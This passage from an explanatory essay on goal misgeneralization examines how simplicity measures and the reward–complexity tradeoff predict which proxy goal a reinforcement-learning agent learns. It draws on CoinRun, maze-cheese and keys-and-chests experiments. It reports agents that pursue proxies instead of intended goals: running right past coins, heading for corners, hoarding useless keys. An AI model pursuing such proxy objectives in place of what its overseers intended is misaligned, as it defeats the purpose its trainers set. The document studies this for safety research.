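If one function is d symbols shorter than another in Q, then in P the first could be up to 19 symbols longer than in Q, and the second up to 10 symbols shorter. The theorem therefore guarantees that the order stays the same only if d is greater than 29. Quus is 2 symbols shorter than plus in Q but 11 symbols longer in P. Both differences are below 29, so this reversal is consistent with the theorem.

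The constant c is far larger for full-size programming languages, since an interpreter for one of them can run to thousands of lines. This hardly matters for compressing a library of books, because c stays fixed as the books get longer, but it matters a great deal for comparing two goals that differ by a clause. Specialists therefore prove only theorems that hold for every choice of universal machine, and state all probabilities up to a constant factor, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes as standard practice in the field. "Plus is simpler than quus" cannot be such a theorem, since it is true in P and false in Q.

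We might try to settle on one language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a way to encode programs, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. It concedes that this by no means solves the problem.

Another idea is to count what each language has built in as part of the description. The forum post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives the example of code that draws a scene. The code is shorter if it follows the conventions of the library it uses, but the total length of code and library is about the same whichever conventions we pick. For P and Q, that would mean adding the size of a circuit for + or for ⊕. The circuit for ⊕ presumably needs everything that the circuit for + needs, as well as two comparisons, so plus would count as simpler. But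 we would then be measuring descriptions of circuits, and the language used for those descriptions could have a single sign for a quus circuit.

### Grue, and simplicity as work

The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue", the earlier example of an unnatural property, to raise the same difficulty for scientific hypotheses. *The Simplest Hypothesis* (Harman, 1988) discusses a version in which a thing is grue if someone observes it before 2000 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined by 1988 was both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems much simpler than its rival when we state the rival in terms of green and blue, but not when we write it as "all emeralds are grue".

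Whether "grue" abbreviates something longer depends on which words a speaker starts with. It does for us, but for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the abbreviation, meaning "grue if observed before 2000, and otherwise bleen". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems that, it argues, a theory of induction based on description length can overcome, but admits that the arguments have probably not convinced the scientific world.

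Harman's way out is to stop counting symbols and count work. Suppose we have four measurements of a quantity F that depends on X: F(1) = 2, F(3) = 6, F(4) = 8 and F(9) = 18. Two hypotheses that fit are:

F(X) = 2X
F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9)

The added product is zero at exactly the four values that we have measured. The second formula has 28 symbols and the first has 7, but we can shorten the second to F(X) = 2$X by inventing an operation $ that does the whole calculation. Predicting F(7) takes one step with the first hypothesis, 2 × 7 = 14. With the second, we have to calculate 14 + 6 × 4 × 3 × (−2) = 14 − 144 = −130, which takes several steps whether or not we write it with a $. Harman proposes to measure a hypothesis's complexity by the processing that someone needs to connect it with the data, counted in steps that are immediately obvious to that person.

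Quus scores badly on this measure for anyone who learned arithmetic in the usual way, because they have to check the size of both numbers before adding them. Harman calls a theory "parasitic" when its explanations modify those of another theory, and he counts the extra work against it.

Harman says that his measure, which counts the work needed to reach conclusions from a hypothesis, is relative to a person. Someone who has to work out 4 × 7 by repeated addition finds multiplication complex, and finds it simpler once they know the table. A Martian taught quus might see immediately that 68 ⊕ 57 = 5. Counting work also doesn't fully rule out grue, because "all emeralds are grue" leads more directly to conclusions about which things are grue. Harman answers that we want to know which things are green, so we should count the work needed to reach those conclusions. He defends the preference for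 simple hypotheses as practical, since they are easier to use, and doubts that we have any independent source of information about what is likely to be true.

The number of steps a given processor needs is a more promising measure of simplicity than description length for predicting what a network will learn. Description length depends on which language we choose, whereas the number of steps is a fact about the processor, which here is the network itself. Many readers will find this measure disappointing as an account of why a simple theory is likely to be true.

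### How many random networks compute a function

One way to base the measure of simplicity on the network itself is to set its parameters at random and see which function it computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this with a network small enough to study exhaustively. It has seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The units are ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and give zero otherwise.

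Seven binary inputs can occur in 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. In ten billion random draws, some functions turned up many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly be no repeats. The frequencies closely followed the formula 1/(r ln 2^128), where r is a function's rank from most to least common. By that formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

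The common functions were simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function as its string of 128 outputs and measured how well the string compressed. They compared the results with a bound from earlier work on random inputs to simple maps:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) + b)

P(x) is the probability that random parameters give the function x, K̃(x) is an approximation to its description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on x. If a is 1, each extra bit of description length halves the upper bound on P(x), so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. The bound gives the form that any bias must take, but the evidence that a network has such a bias comes from the experiment.

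The share of random parameter settings that give a function is a definite number once we fix the network's architecture and the way we draw its parameters, and in these experiments different ways of drawing them made little difference. The architecture takes the place of the programming language, and we can't redesign it afterwards to favour the function we prefer. K̃ still involves a choice, since the other measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues tried, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, correlated with compression without matching it. But K̃ is only used to explain the shares, so a forecaster who already knew them wouldn't need it.

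For goals, they are out of reach. A policy is a function too, so in principle we could compare the share of settings that give coin-seekers with the share that give right-runners. In practice a random network would hardly ever get past the first few obstacles, and we would be sampling more or less forever. Training also isn't random sampling. To get from one to the other, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume informally that training picks almost evenly among the settings that make no errors on the training data. (The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is a related measure that can be estimated for a network after training, from how broad the low-loss region around its parameters is.)

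### Features that are easy to pick up

Another group of measures is based on how hard it is to extract a particular feature from the input. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns to label examples. A *shortcut feature* is an easily learned cue that predicts the right label in training but not in general, so it is analogous to an agent's proxy goal.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave one of the first precise definitions of a feature's simplicity in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. (This is a different Shah from the one who studied goal misgeneralization.) They count the fewest straight cuts needed to separate the two labels using that feature alone. In their "linear" feature, one label has positive values and the other negative, so a single cut at zero is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the labels alternate in five bands along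 the line, which takes four cuts, and a 7-slab feature takes six.

They then built examples out of 50 such features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, each enough on its own to predict every label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 all at once made no difference. When they removed the linear feature before training, the same networks learned the 5-slab features and reached 100% accuracy, so these had not been too hard to learn. When the choice was between one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab ones, networks relied on the 5-slab feature alone, which suggests that a feature's simplicity matters only relative to the other features available.

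The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit and ignored the photograph, although a network given only the photographs could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

These are all ties or near ties. In their last experiment, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues broke the tie in favour of the complex features by adding noise to the linear feature, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while each 7-slab feature could give 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and got about 95% of new examples right. A strong enough bias can therefore override clear evidence in the data, at least for small networks on this synthetic task.

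The number of cuts a feature needs doesn't capture everything that makes it easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's main experiment, each example has a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right at most that often. The experiment encodes both in a list of 100 numbers but multiplies the shortcut by a larger factor, which makes it easier to extract. A single cut is enough for either feature, so they are equally simple by the measure of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues.

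Networks nevertheless relied on the more amplified feature when the two were equally predictive and, with enough amplification, even when it was less predictive. When a shortcut that was right 85% of the time had 64 times the strength of the other feature, networks relied on it more than was optimal. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones, and networks made only of linear units showed little bias. Hermann and colleagues also prove, for an idealised two-layer network and with some approximations, that availability makes no difference with linear units, whereas with ReLUs the more available of two equally predictive features always has more influence.

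In images, size can have the same effect as volume. Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape giving a clue to the label. A standard image network favoured the larger shape, even where its clue was less reliable. On photographs of land and water birds, networks relied on the background more than was warranted by how well it predicted the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings.

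"Available" can become as circular as "favored by the inductive biases", since Hermann and colleagues introduce the term for whatever makes a network use a feature more than statistics alone would predict. Their experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers set the volume or the size before observing the results. Measuring availability in a network that is already learning is less reliable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label, so the measurement partly reflects predictivity. The measurement could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than others in the same photographs.

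### Measuring the cost of learning

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the learner. They trace much of the bias to the activation function, the rule (such as ReLU) by which each unit turns its input into an output. They measure a network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along a straight line between two training inputs. Then they use a search procedure to design a new activation function for each of more than 20 datasets.

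For classifying images, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. When it started from a ReLU, it arrived at a smooth version that practitioners already use. Teney and colleagues think this is no accident, since the field developed its designs largely on such tasks. Elsewhere the simplicity bias got in the way:

- On 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, where a change from Saturday to Sunday may matter a lot, ordinary networks did worse than decision trees. The new activation functions closed the gap.
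- When a network had to give a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, the new functions improved accuracy, and the better networks were more complex.
- In addition with a remainder (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27), networks with the new functions learned about ten times faster. The functions that the search found for such tasks look like waves.

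That last case is close to building ⊕ into a language. Remainders repeat at regular intervals, as waves do, so a network of wave-like units starts with most of what it needs to compute them.

The choice of activation function also affects which shortcut a network learns. When trained on collages of a digit and a photograph that both indicated the label, ReLU networks used the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. One of the new activation functions shifted them towards the photograph, and another towards the digit, but with long enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple features. Whether the digit counts as simpler than the photograph therefore depends partly on the activation function.

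Architectures differ in similar ways. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) cites evidence that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are more strongly biased than LSTMs, an older design, towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips. This kind of simplicity can differ sharply from short description length. The parity function, which tells whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short description, but flipping any bit changes its output.

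Paren used a harder version, in which the network also has to discover which half of the bits to count. With 8,000 examples, a transformer and a plain multi-layer network both learned the task for 16-bit strings. With ten times the data and the same number of training steps, the plain network learned it for 22 bits, while the transformer did no better than chance at 18. When the training steps were increased in proportion to the data, the transformer solved the 18-bit task perfectly. Across the noisy versions of the task, the transformer handled unreliable labels better than the plain network did, but long strings worse. It also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the difference isn't due to architecture alone. Whatever the cause, a fixed ranking of functions from simple to complex wouldn't capture this difference.

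Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, return to description length but use the learner itself as the language. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels and then correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

L + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

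where L is the cost of describing the rule. To estimate L for a feature, they train fresh networks on larger and larger samples in which only that feature is informative, and add up how much worse the early predictions are than the final ones. A rule is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it.

The formula predicts when a network should give up a shortcut. Suppose a digit's shape takes 1,000 more bits to learn than its colour, the shortcut, but saves a tenth of a bit on every label. Colour then has the lower total up to 10,000 examples, and shape does after that. If the two features predict the labels equally well, shape saves nothing, and colour keeps the lower total however much data there is. L alone therefore determines the choice when the features tie exactly, but a slightly more predictive feature can still have the lower total if N is large enough.

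Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. The network had to say whether a digit was below or above 5, and the colour was an easy but less reliable clue. In a second set-up, small watermarks gave a reliable clue that took a lot of memorising. They varied how reliable and how complex the clues were, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of real networks. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden switch, and the researchers knew in advance which features were available. The result is still a real forecast, because they measured L on data where the features did not compete and used it to predict what would happen where they did.

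The drawback is that measuring L requires running the learner. L shows that shape is harder to learn than colour for this kind of network, but not why. It also changes with the network's history, as Marty and colleagues note, because a network that has already trained on varied images may have learned to recognise shape before the task begins.

### "Go right" and "get the coin"

The length of a goal's description in English does not always predict which goal an agent will learn. "Go right" is shorter than "get the coin", and most people would say it is simpler. But Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. "Get the cheese" is shorter than "go to the top-right corner", yet when the researchers moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner.

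A programmer with access to the game's internal variables would find the two CoinRun goals about equally simple. One rule compares the character's position with the coin's, and the other compares it with the end of the level. The agent's network gets only a grid of pixels and has to produce a move. To go right, it can press "right" nearly all the time and jump when something is in the way. It has to learn to jump for either goal. To get the coin wherever it is, the network must also pick out a small patch of yellow, tell which direction it lies in, and adjust its moves. The coin is off the screen for much of a level, so the network also needs some way to search for it. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, this extra work earns no additional reward.

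| Measure | What we must fix first | "Go right" against "get the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Words of English | Nothing more | "Go right" is shorter by a word |
| Program length | A language and its built-in variables | About equal, given the positions of coin and wall |
| Share of random settings | The architecture and how we draw parameters | Too rare to estimate by sampling |
| Number of straight cuts | A list of separate features | Hard to apply to pixels and moves |
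| Size in the image | Which objects serve as cues | The wall at the end is larger than the coin |
| Cost of learning | The whole learner, including earlier training | Measurable, by training on each goal separately |

The amount of training needed to learn a goal seems to be the best measure of its simplicity, because it reflects the pixels, the moves and the network together, and we can measure it before training an agent on levels that fit both goals. For CoinRun, we could train some agents on levels where the coin's place varies and others on levels with no coin, where reaching the end earns the reward, then compare how many levels each group needs. Marty and colleagues tested only classifiers, so we don't yet know whether this comparison would predict which goal an agent learns.

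Any result would hold only for one set of observations and actions. If the designers gave the agent a button that moves it one step towards the coin, "get the coin" would just mean pressing that button, much as quus can be written with three symbols in Q.

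## How training trades reward against simplicity

Training trades reward against simplicity, so it can produce a policy with a simple proxy goal even if that policy earns slightly less reward than a more complex alternative. Forecasters therefore need a measure of simplicity even when policies differ in reward. People often describe training as two separate steps, in which it first finds the policies that earn the most reward and the learner's bias towards simplicity then chooses among them. Under that description, simplicity would matter only for exact ties.

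Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained classifiers that relied on a simple feature over more accurate ones, which is evidence against the view that simplicity only decides between options that fit the training equally well. Agents may also trade some reward for simplicity, and if they do, forecasters need to know how much.

### A mouse that learned neither goal exactly

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was on a random free square within the top-right 5-by-5 region. A mouse that went to the top-right corner and stopped would often miss the cheese, so "go to the top-right corner" would earn less reward than "get the cheese". According to the two-step picture, the mouse should therefore have learned to seek the cheese.

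Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the training region and the mouse came to a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the runs. In others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance is an odd predictor for an agent that cares only about reward, since walls make it irrelevant to how soon the mouse can eat.

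The network's internal workings also suggest more than one goal. At one layer, 11 of its 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Setting just one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze. One edit to the activations made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, another made it more likely to go to the top right, and the two did not cancel out when combined. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that the situation determines which one guides the mouse.

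This is a good objection to the usual list of candidates, but a weaker one to the idea that reward comes first. By the end of training, such a mouse gets the cheese in nearly every training maze. A rule like "head for the top right, and go for any cheese that is close" would do that, so the mouse's actual policy may well have been among the policies that earned high reward. Someone who compared only "get the cheese" with "go to the corner" would still have predicted wrongly, because the network learned a mixture of the two.

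To show that reward does not strictly take priority over simplicity, researchers need an example of training settling on a policy that earns clearly less reward than an available alternative. This requires a task whose best possible return is known exactly. It also helps to have a theory that predicts when training should settle on such a policy.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

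The theory uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed as a measure of a network's complexity. Take a trained network and consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most c higher. Let V(c) be the volume that these settings fill. As c gets smaller, V(c) shrinks roughly like a power of c, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines the LLC as that power, λ:

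V(c) ~ c^λ

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays within c of its minimum when w lies between −√c and √c, an interval whose length is proportional to c^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter and the interval's length is proportional to c^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to c, so λ is 1. If the second parameter doesn't affect the loss, λ is 1/2 again.

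A parameter that has to take a precise value adds a half to λ, and one that doesn't matter adds nothing. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that training has to set fewer parameters precisely.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated λ exactly for a tiny network that compresses six features into two numbers and then approximately reconstructs them. One solution stores five of the features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, with a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another stores all six as a hexagon, with a higher λ of 8.5 but a lower loss of 0.048. Storing the sixth feature fixes three more parameters, which accounts for the extra 1.5 in λ.

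It is usually much harder to tell which of two solutions has the lower λ. In a discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a reader considers a model with only 15 parameters that learns polynomials, and is unsure which of two functions is simpler by this measure. The description of a goal, such as "get the cheese", doesn't determine λ, because λ depends on the particular setting of the parameters, and two networks that behave identically can have different values.

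### The free energy formula

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues prove a formula for how an idealised learner weighs reward against λ. They extend singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

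The idealised learner spreads probability over all parameter settings rather than settling on one network. It starts from an initial distribution, the *prior*, and updates it as it sees more attempts at the task, or *trajectories*. After n trajectories, it multiplies the prior probability of each setting by exp(−n × regret), where regret is how much less return the setting gets than the best policy, as estimated from those trajectories. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating would use the probability of the data instead of this regret term. Elliott and colleagues base the substitution on a principle from control theory, that probability should fall exponentially with cost.

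Now take a small region of parameter space around one solution, and add up the weight of all the settings in it. The *free energy* F of the region is minus the logarithm of that total, so a lower F means more probability. The formula is

F ≈ nG + λ log n

where G is the regret of the solution and log is the natural logarithm. A rough argument shows where the two terms come from:

1. Settings whose regret is well above G + 1/n hardly count, because the exponential makes their weight tiny.
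2. Settings within about 1/n of G each have a weight of about exp(−nG).
3. By the definition of λ, these settings fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ.
4. The total weight is therefore about exp(−nG) × n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is nG + λ log n.

The first term penalizes lost reward and grows in proportion to n. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly, with log n. Between a thousand trajectories and a million, nG becomes a thousand times larger, while log n only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. Complexity therefore matters most early on. In the similar formula that Marty and colleagues used for classifiers, the penalty for a rule's complexity is fixed.

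### How long the simpler solution leads

Compare a simple solution, with regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁, to a complex one with regret G₂ and coefficient λ₂. Write δG = G₁ − G₂ for the extra reward that the simple solution loses, and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁ for how much simpler it is. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

F₁ − F₂ ≈ nδG − δλ log n

The odds in favour of the simple solution are therefore about n^δλ × exp(−nδG). They are even when the two terms are equal, which happens at a number of trajectories n* such that

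n*/log n* = δλ/δG

(This equation also has a second solution, usually just above n = 1, where the formula means nothing because it holds only for large n.)

The table gives the odds when δλ is 2, first for an exact tie and then for a near tie in which the simple solution loses 0.01 per trajectory.

| Trajectories n | Odds on the simple solution, δG = 0 | Odds on the simple solution, δG = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
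| 10 | 100 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 to 1 | about 3,700 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 1,457 | about 2,100,000 to 1 | even |
| 2,000 | 4,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 121 |

In an exact tie, the simpler solution leads at every n, and more training on the same levels increases its odds as n to the power δλ. In a near tie, the simpler solution leads up to n* and then quickly loses. The two-step picture describes this learner accurately only when n is very large.

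We can also write the condition for the simple solution to lead as δG < (δλ log n)/n. The right-hand side is a threshold that plays the same role as the training precision ε in the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, since a proxy goal survives if it loses less reward than the threshold. But their ε admits every policy that loses little enough, however far-fetched, while this threshold depends on how much simpler a policy is than its rival. A policy that needs extra machinery to stand still in 20 particular levels presumably has a higher λ than one that always fetches the coin, so it gets no allowance for lost reward.

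### A mouse that went to the corner first

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training shows the same pattern. They used the 13-by-13 cheese task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues but removed the walls inside the maze, which leaves 121 open squares. The mouse gets one point for reaching the cheese, multiplied by γ for each step of delay. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the researchers could calculate any policy's regret exactly.

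A *mixing parameter* α sets how often training separates the two goals. With probability α, the cheese appears on a random square, and otherwise it is in the top-left corner. This α differs slightly from the one in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, because a random square is sometimes on the way to the corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers and learns by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them.

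At intermediate values of α, the mouse's policy typically went through three phases, with long plateaus between sudden changes. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC in 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
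| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Some policies pass through phase 2a, which is the same as 2b except that the mouse doesn't try to pass through the cheese. At each change of phase, regret fell and the LLC estimate rose, both sharply. Chen and colleagues had seen these "opposing staircases" when training their tiny network, and Elliott and colleagues predicted they would appear in reinforcement learning too.

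Unlike the earlier maze network, the plateau in phase 2b provides evidence against the two-step picture. A mouse that exactly follows the phase 2b policy misses the cheese in about 71% of levels where the cheese is on a random square. At α = 0.6, that is over 40% of all levels. Training still stayed at this policy for a long time before it found the better one. Because it did eventually find the better policy, the result applies to agents whose training stops early or contains so few distinguishing levels that the plateau lasts very long.

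The timing of the phases also partly fits the formula. Agents reached phase 2b sooner when γ was lower. A lower γ discounts delayed rewards more heavily, which increases the regret of wandering up and left at random, and a larger δG means a smaller n*. But a larger difference in reward also strengthens the signal in ordinary training, so this result would be expected even without the formula. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse skipped phase 2b. This is consistent with the formula, since a middle solution may not have the lowest free energy at any n.

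The LLC estimate might be only an indirect measure of regret, since a policy that earns more reward has more to lose when its parameters change. To obtain the estimate, the researchers let the parameters drift randomly around their trained values, with a pull back towards those values and towards low regret, and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. An estimate of 329 therefore means that drifting raised the mouse's regret by about a third of a point on average. It also means that the estimate describes a fairly wide neighbourhood, whereas λ is defined for a vanishingly small one. Elliott and colleagues found in 23 runs that the estimate does not simply rise in proportion as regret falls, but it could still depend on regret in a more complicated way.

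In phase 3, the LLC estimate slowly fell again while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Training had apparently produced simpler implementations of the same policy. Forecasters therefore can't assign one fixed λ to the goal "get the cheese".

### Putting numbers into the formula

The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that δλ, the difference between the mean estimates for phases 2b and 3, stays at about 202.5 when α changes. A mouse that follows phase 2b exactly loses about 0.62 points, after discounting, for each level with randomly placed cheese, so δG is about 0.62 × α.

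| Share of levels with random cheese (α) | δG | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | about 4,600 |
| 8% | 0.05 | about 43,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.005 | about 534,000 |
| none | 0 | never |

Making the distinguishing levels ten times rarer keeps the corner-seeking policy ahead for slightly more than ten times as long. The switch away from that policy is abrupt. With δG at 0.05, the odds are about 35,000 to 1 in its favour at 43,000 trajectories and about 200,000 to 1 against it at 43,500.

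These numbers don't predict when real training will switch. Elliott and colleagues used 9,600 trajectories for every update of the network, so an n* of 4,600 would fall within the first update. In the run they present in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million trajectories, which is roughly 4,000 times that n*. The formula may give the right order of the phases, but nobody yet knows how to convert its n into an amount of ordinary training.

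The assumption about δλ is also doubtful, especially in the last row. The LLC depends on the training distribution, because a change to the parameters matters only if it affects reward in levels that training includes. When the cheese is always in the corner, phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret, and changes that would impair the mouse's pursuit of cheese elsewhere don't reduce reward. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLC on such levels for networks that had trained with some random cheese. The estimate often jumped or changed direction between the two phases despite their equal regret, but it varied much more from run to run. The measurements are therefore least clear for exact ties, where λ alone should determine the outcome.

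### From an idealised learner to gradient descent

The theorem relies on several assumptions. First, no attempt at the task may earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds if every move has a fixed outcome and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail in games of chance. For solutions that are not optimal, such as phases 1 and 2b, the theorem also needs a condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which must be checked case by case. Finally, the policy must be a perfectly smooth function of the parameters, but the network in the experiment uses ReLUs, which have a kink at zero.

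The formula also leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, and Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior could delay or remove a switch. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula is exact in the limit of unlimited data, but argues that its errors can be enormous for a large network trained on finite data. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that the theory explains how networks generalise.

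The largest gap is between this idealised learner and gradient descent, which adjusts a single network a little at a time. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues use the formula in an argument about alignment, but they acknowledge that gradient descent need not find the most probable parameters. Chen and colleagues conjectured that each sudden change in training has a corresponding switch in the idealised learner behind it. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Elliott and colleagues treat the connection between gradient descent and the idealised learner as an open problem and use the theory only to generate predictions to test.

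Another possible explanation for the staircases is that some things are quicker to learn than others. Researchers have shown that linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, so complexity rises as loss falls. The cheese task may work similarly. Moving up and left earns reward in every level with the cheese in the corner, whatever else the mouse sees, so early updates mostly reinforce those moves. To find the cheese anywhere, the network must learn to connect the cheese's position with the right move, and the reward for doing so comes from fewer levels. A mouse could therefore go through the same phases even if training involved no tradeoff between λ and regret.

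The two explanations make different predictions about a mouse that already seeks the cheese everywhere and then trains only on levels with the cheese in the corner. For the idealised learner, the starting point matters less as n grows, and the corner-seeking policy should replace the cheese-seeking one if its λ is lower on those levels. Gradient descent starts from a policy that already earns full reward, so the reward does not push it towards a different one. Random variation in the updates might still move it slowly towards simpler parameters, as it seems to have done within phase 3, but the mouse's behaviour could stay the same. If so, the goal an agent ends up with depends on the order of its training as well as on which goal is simpler.

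## Testing which goal an agent has learned

The direct way to find out which of two goals an agent has learned is to train it in levels where both goals require the same moves, then test it in levels where they require different ones. The tester has to record which goal the agent's moves serve in the new levels and check that the agent can still play, because if it falls into the first pit, its moves don't show which goal it learned.

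Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind. In all four of their tasks, the agents kept their skills but pursued a proxy instead of the intended goal. Simplicity explains some of these proxies much better than others.

### Coins and corners

For CoinRun, the researchers trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. They counted a failure of ability when an agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and a failure of goal when it reached the end without the coin. Since an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, they also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible.

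Agents that had only found the coin at the right-hand end missed randomly placed coins less often than this baseline. Seeing a coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, although they generally ran past it.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made goal failures much rarer, and more random coins helped further. This gave agents very little incentive to stop running right. The right-running agent in *CoinRun* (2023) picked up 59% of randomly placed coins by accident. At that rate, agents that ran right would have missed the coin in 41% of those levels, losing about 0.8% of the available reward. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained kept heading for its corner for a long time while losing far more than that, so we can't predict when an agent will give up a proxy from the size of the loss alone.

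Langosco and colleagues also varied the maze task in which the cheese was in the top-right corner. They let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and made the region larger for each successive agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese's location.

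A few randomly placed coins achieved more than many slightly displaced pieces of cheese, perhaps because the two sets of levels rule out different goals. The behaviour of the mouse studied by Mini and colleagues fits a mixed rule of heading for the top right and taking any cheese nearby. Moving the cheese around near that corner does not penalise this rule. Placing the coin at random in a CoinRun level, however, can penalise any rule based only on reaching the right-hand end.

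### Too many keys

In the keys-and-chests task, each chest uses up one key and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach them.

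Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because it could succeed at this more often than at opening chests, and collecting keys still correlated with reward in training. Simplicity is a less obvious explanation, since keys and chests are both objects in a maze and "collect keys" does not seem much simpler than "open chests". A forecaster who ranked the two goals only by simplicity would have missed the difference in how often each succeeds.

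### One agent with two proxies

These agents learned by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains an *actor* and a *critic* together. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor learns from those estimates. Here, both used the same underlying network to process images.

To see what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test the actor, they replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, although in a typical run the critic's estimate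 peaked just before the wall.

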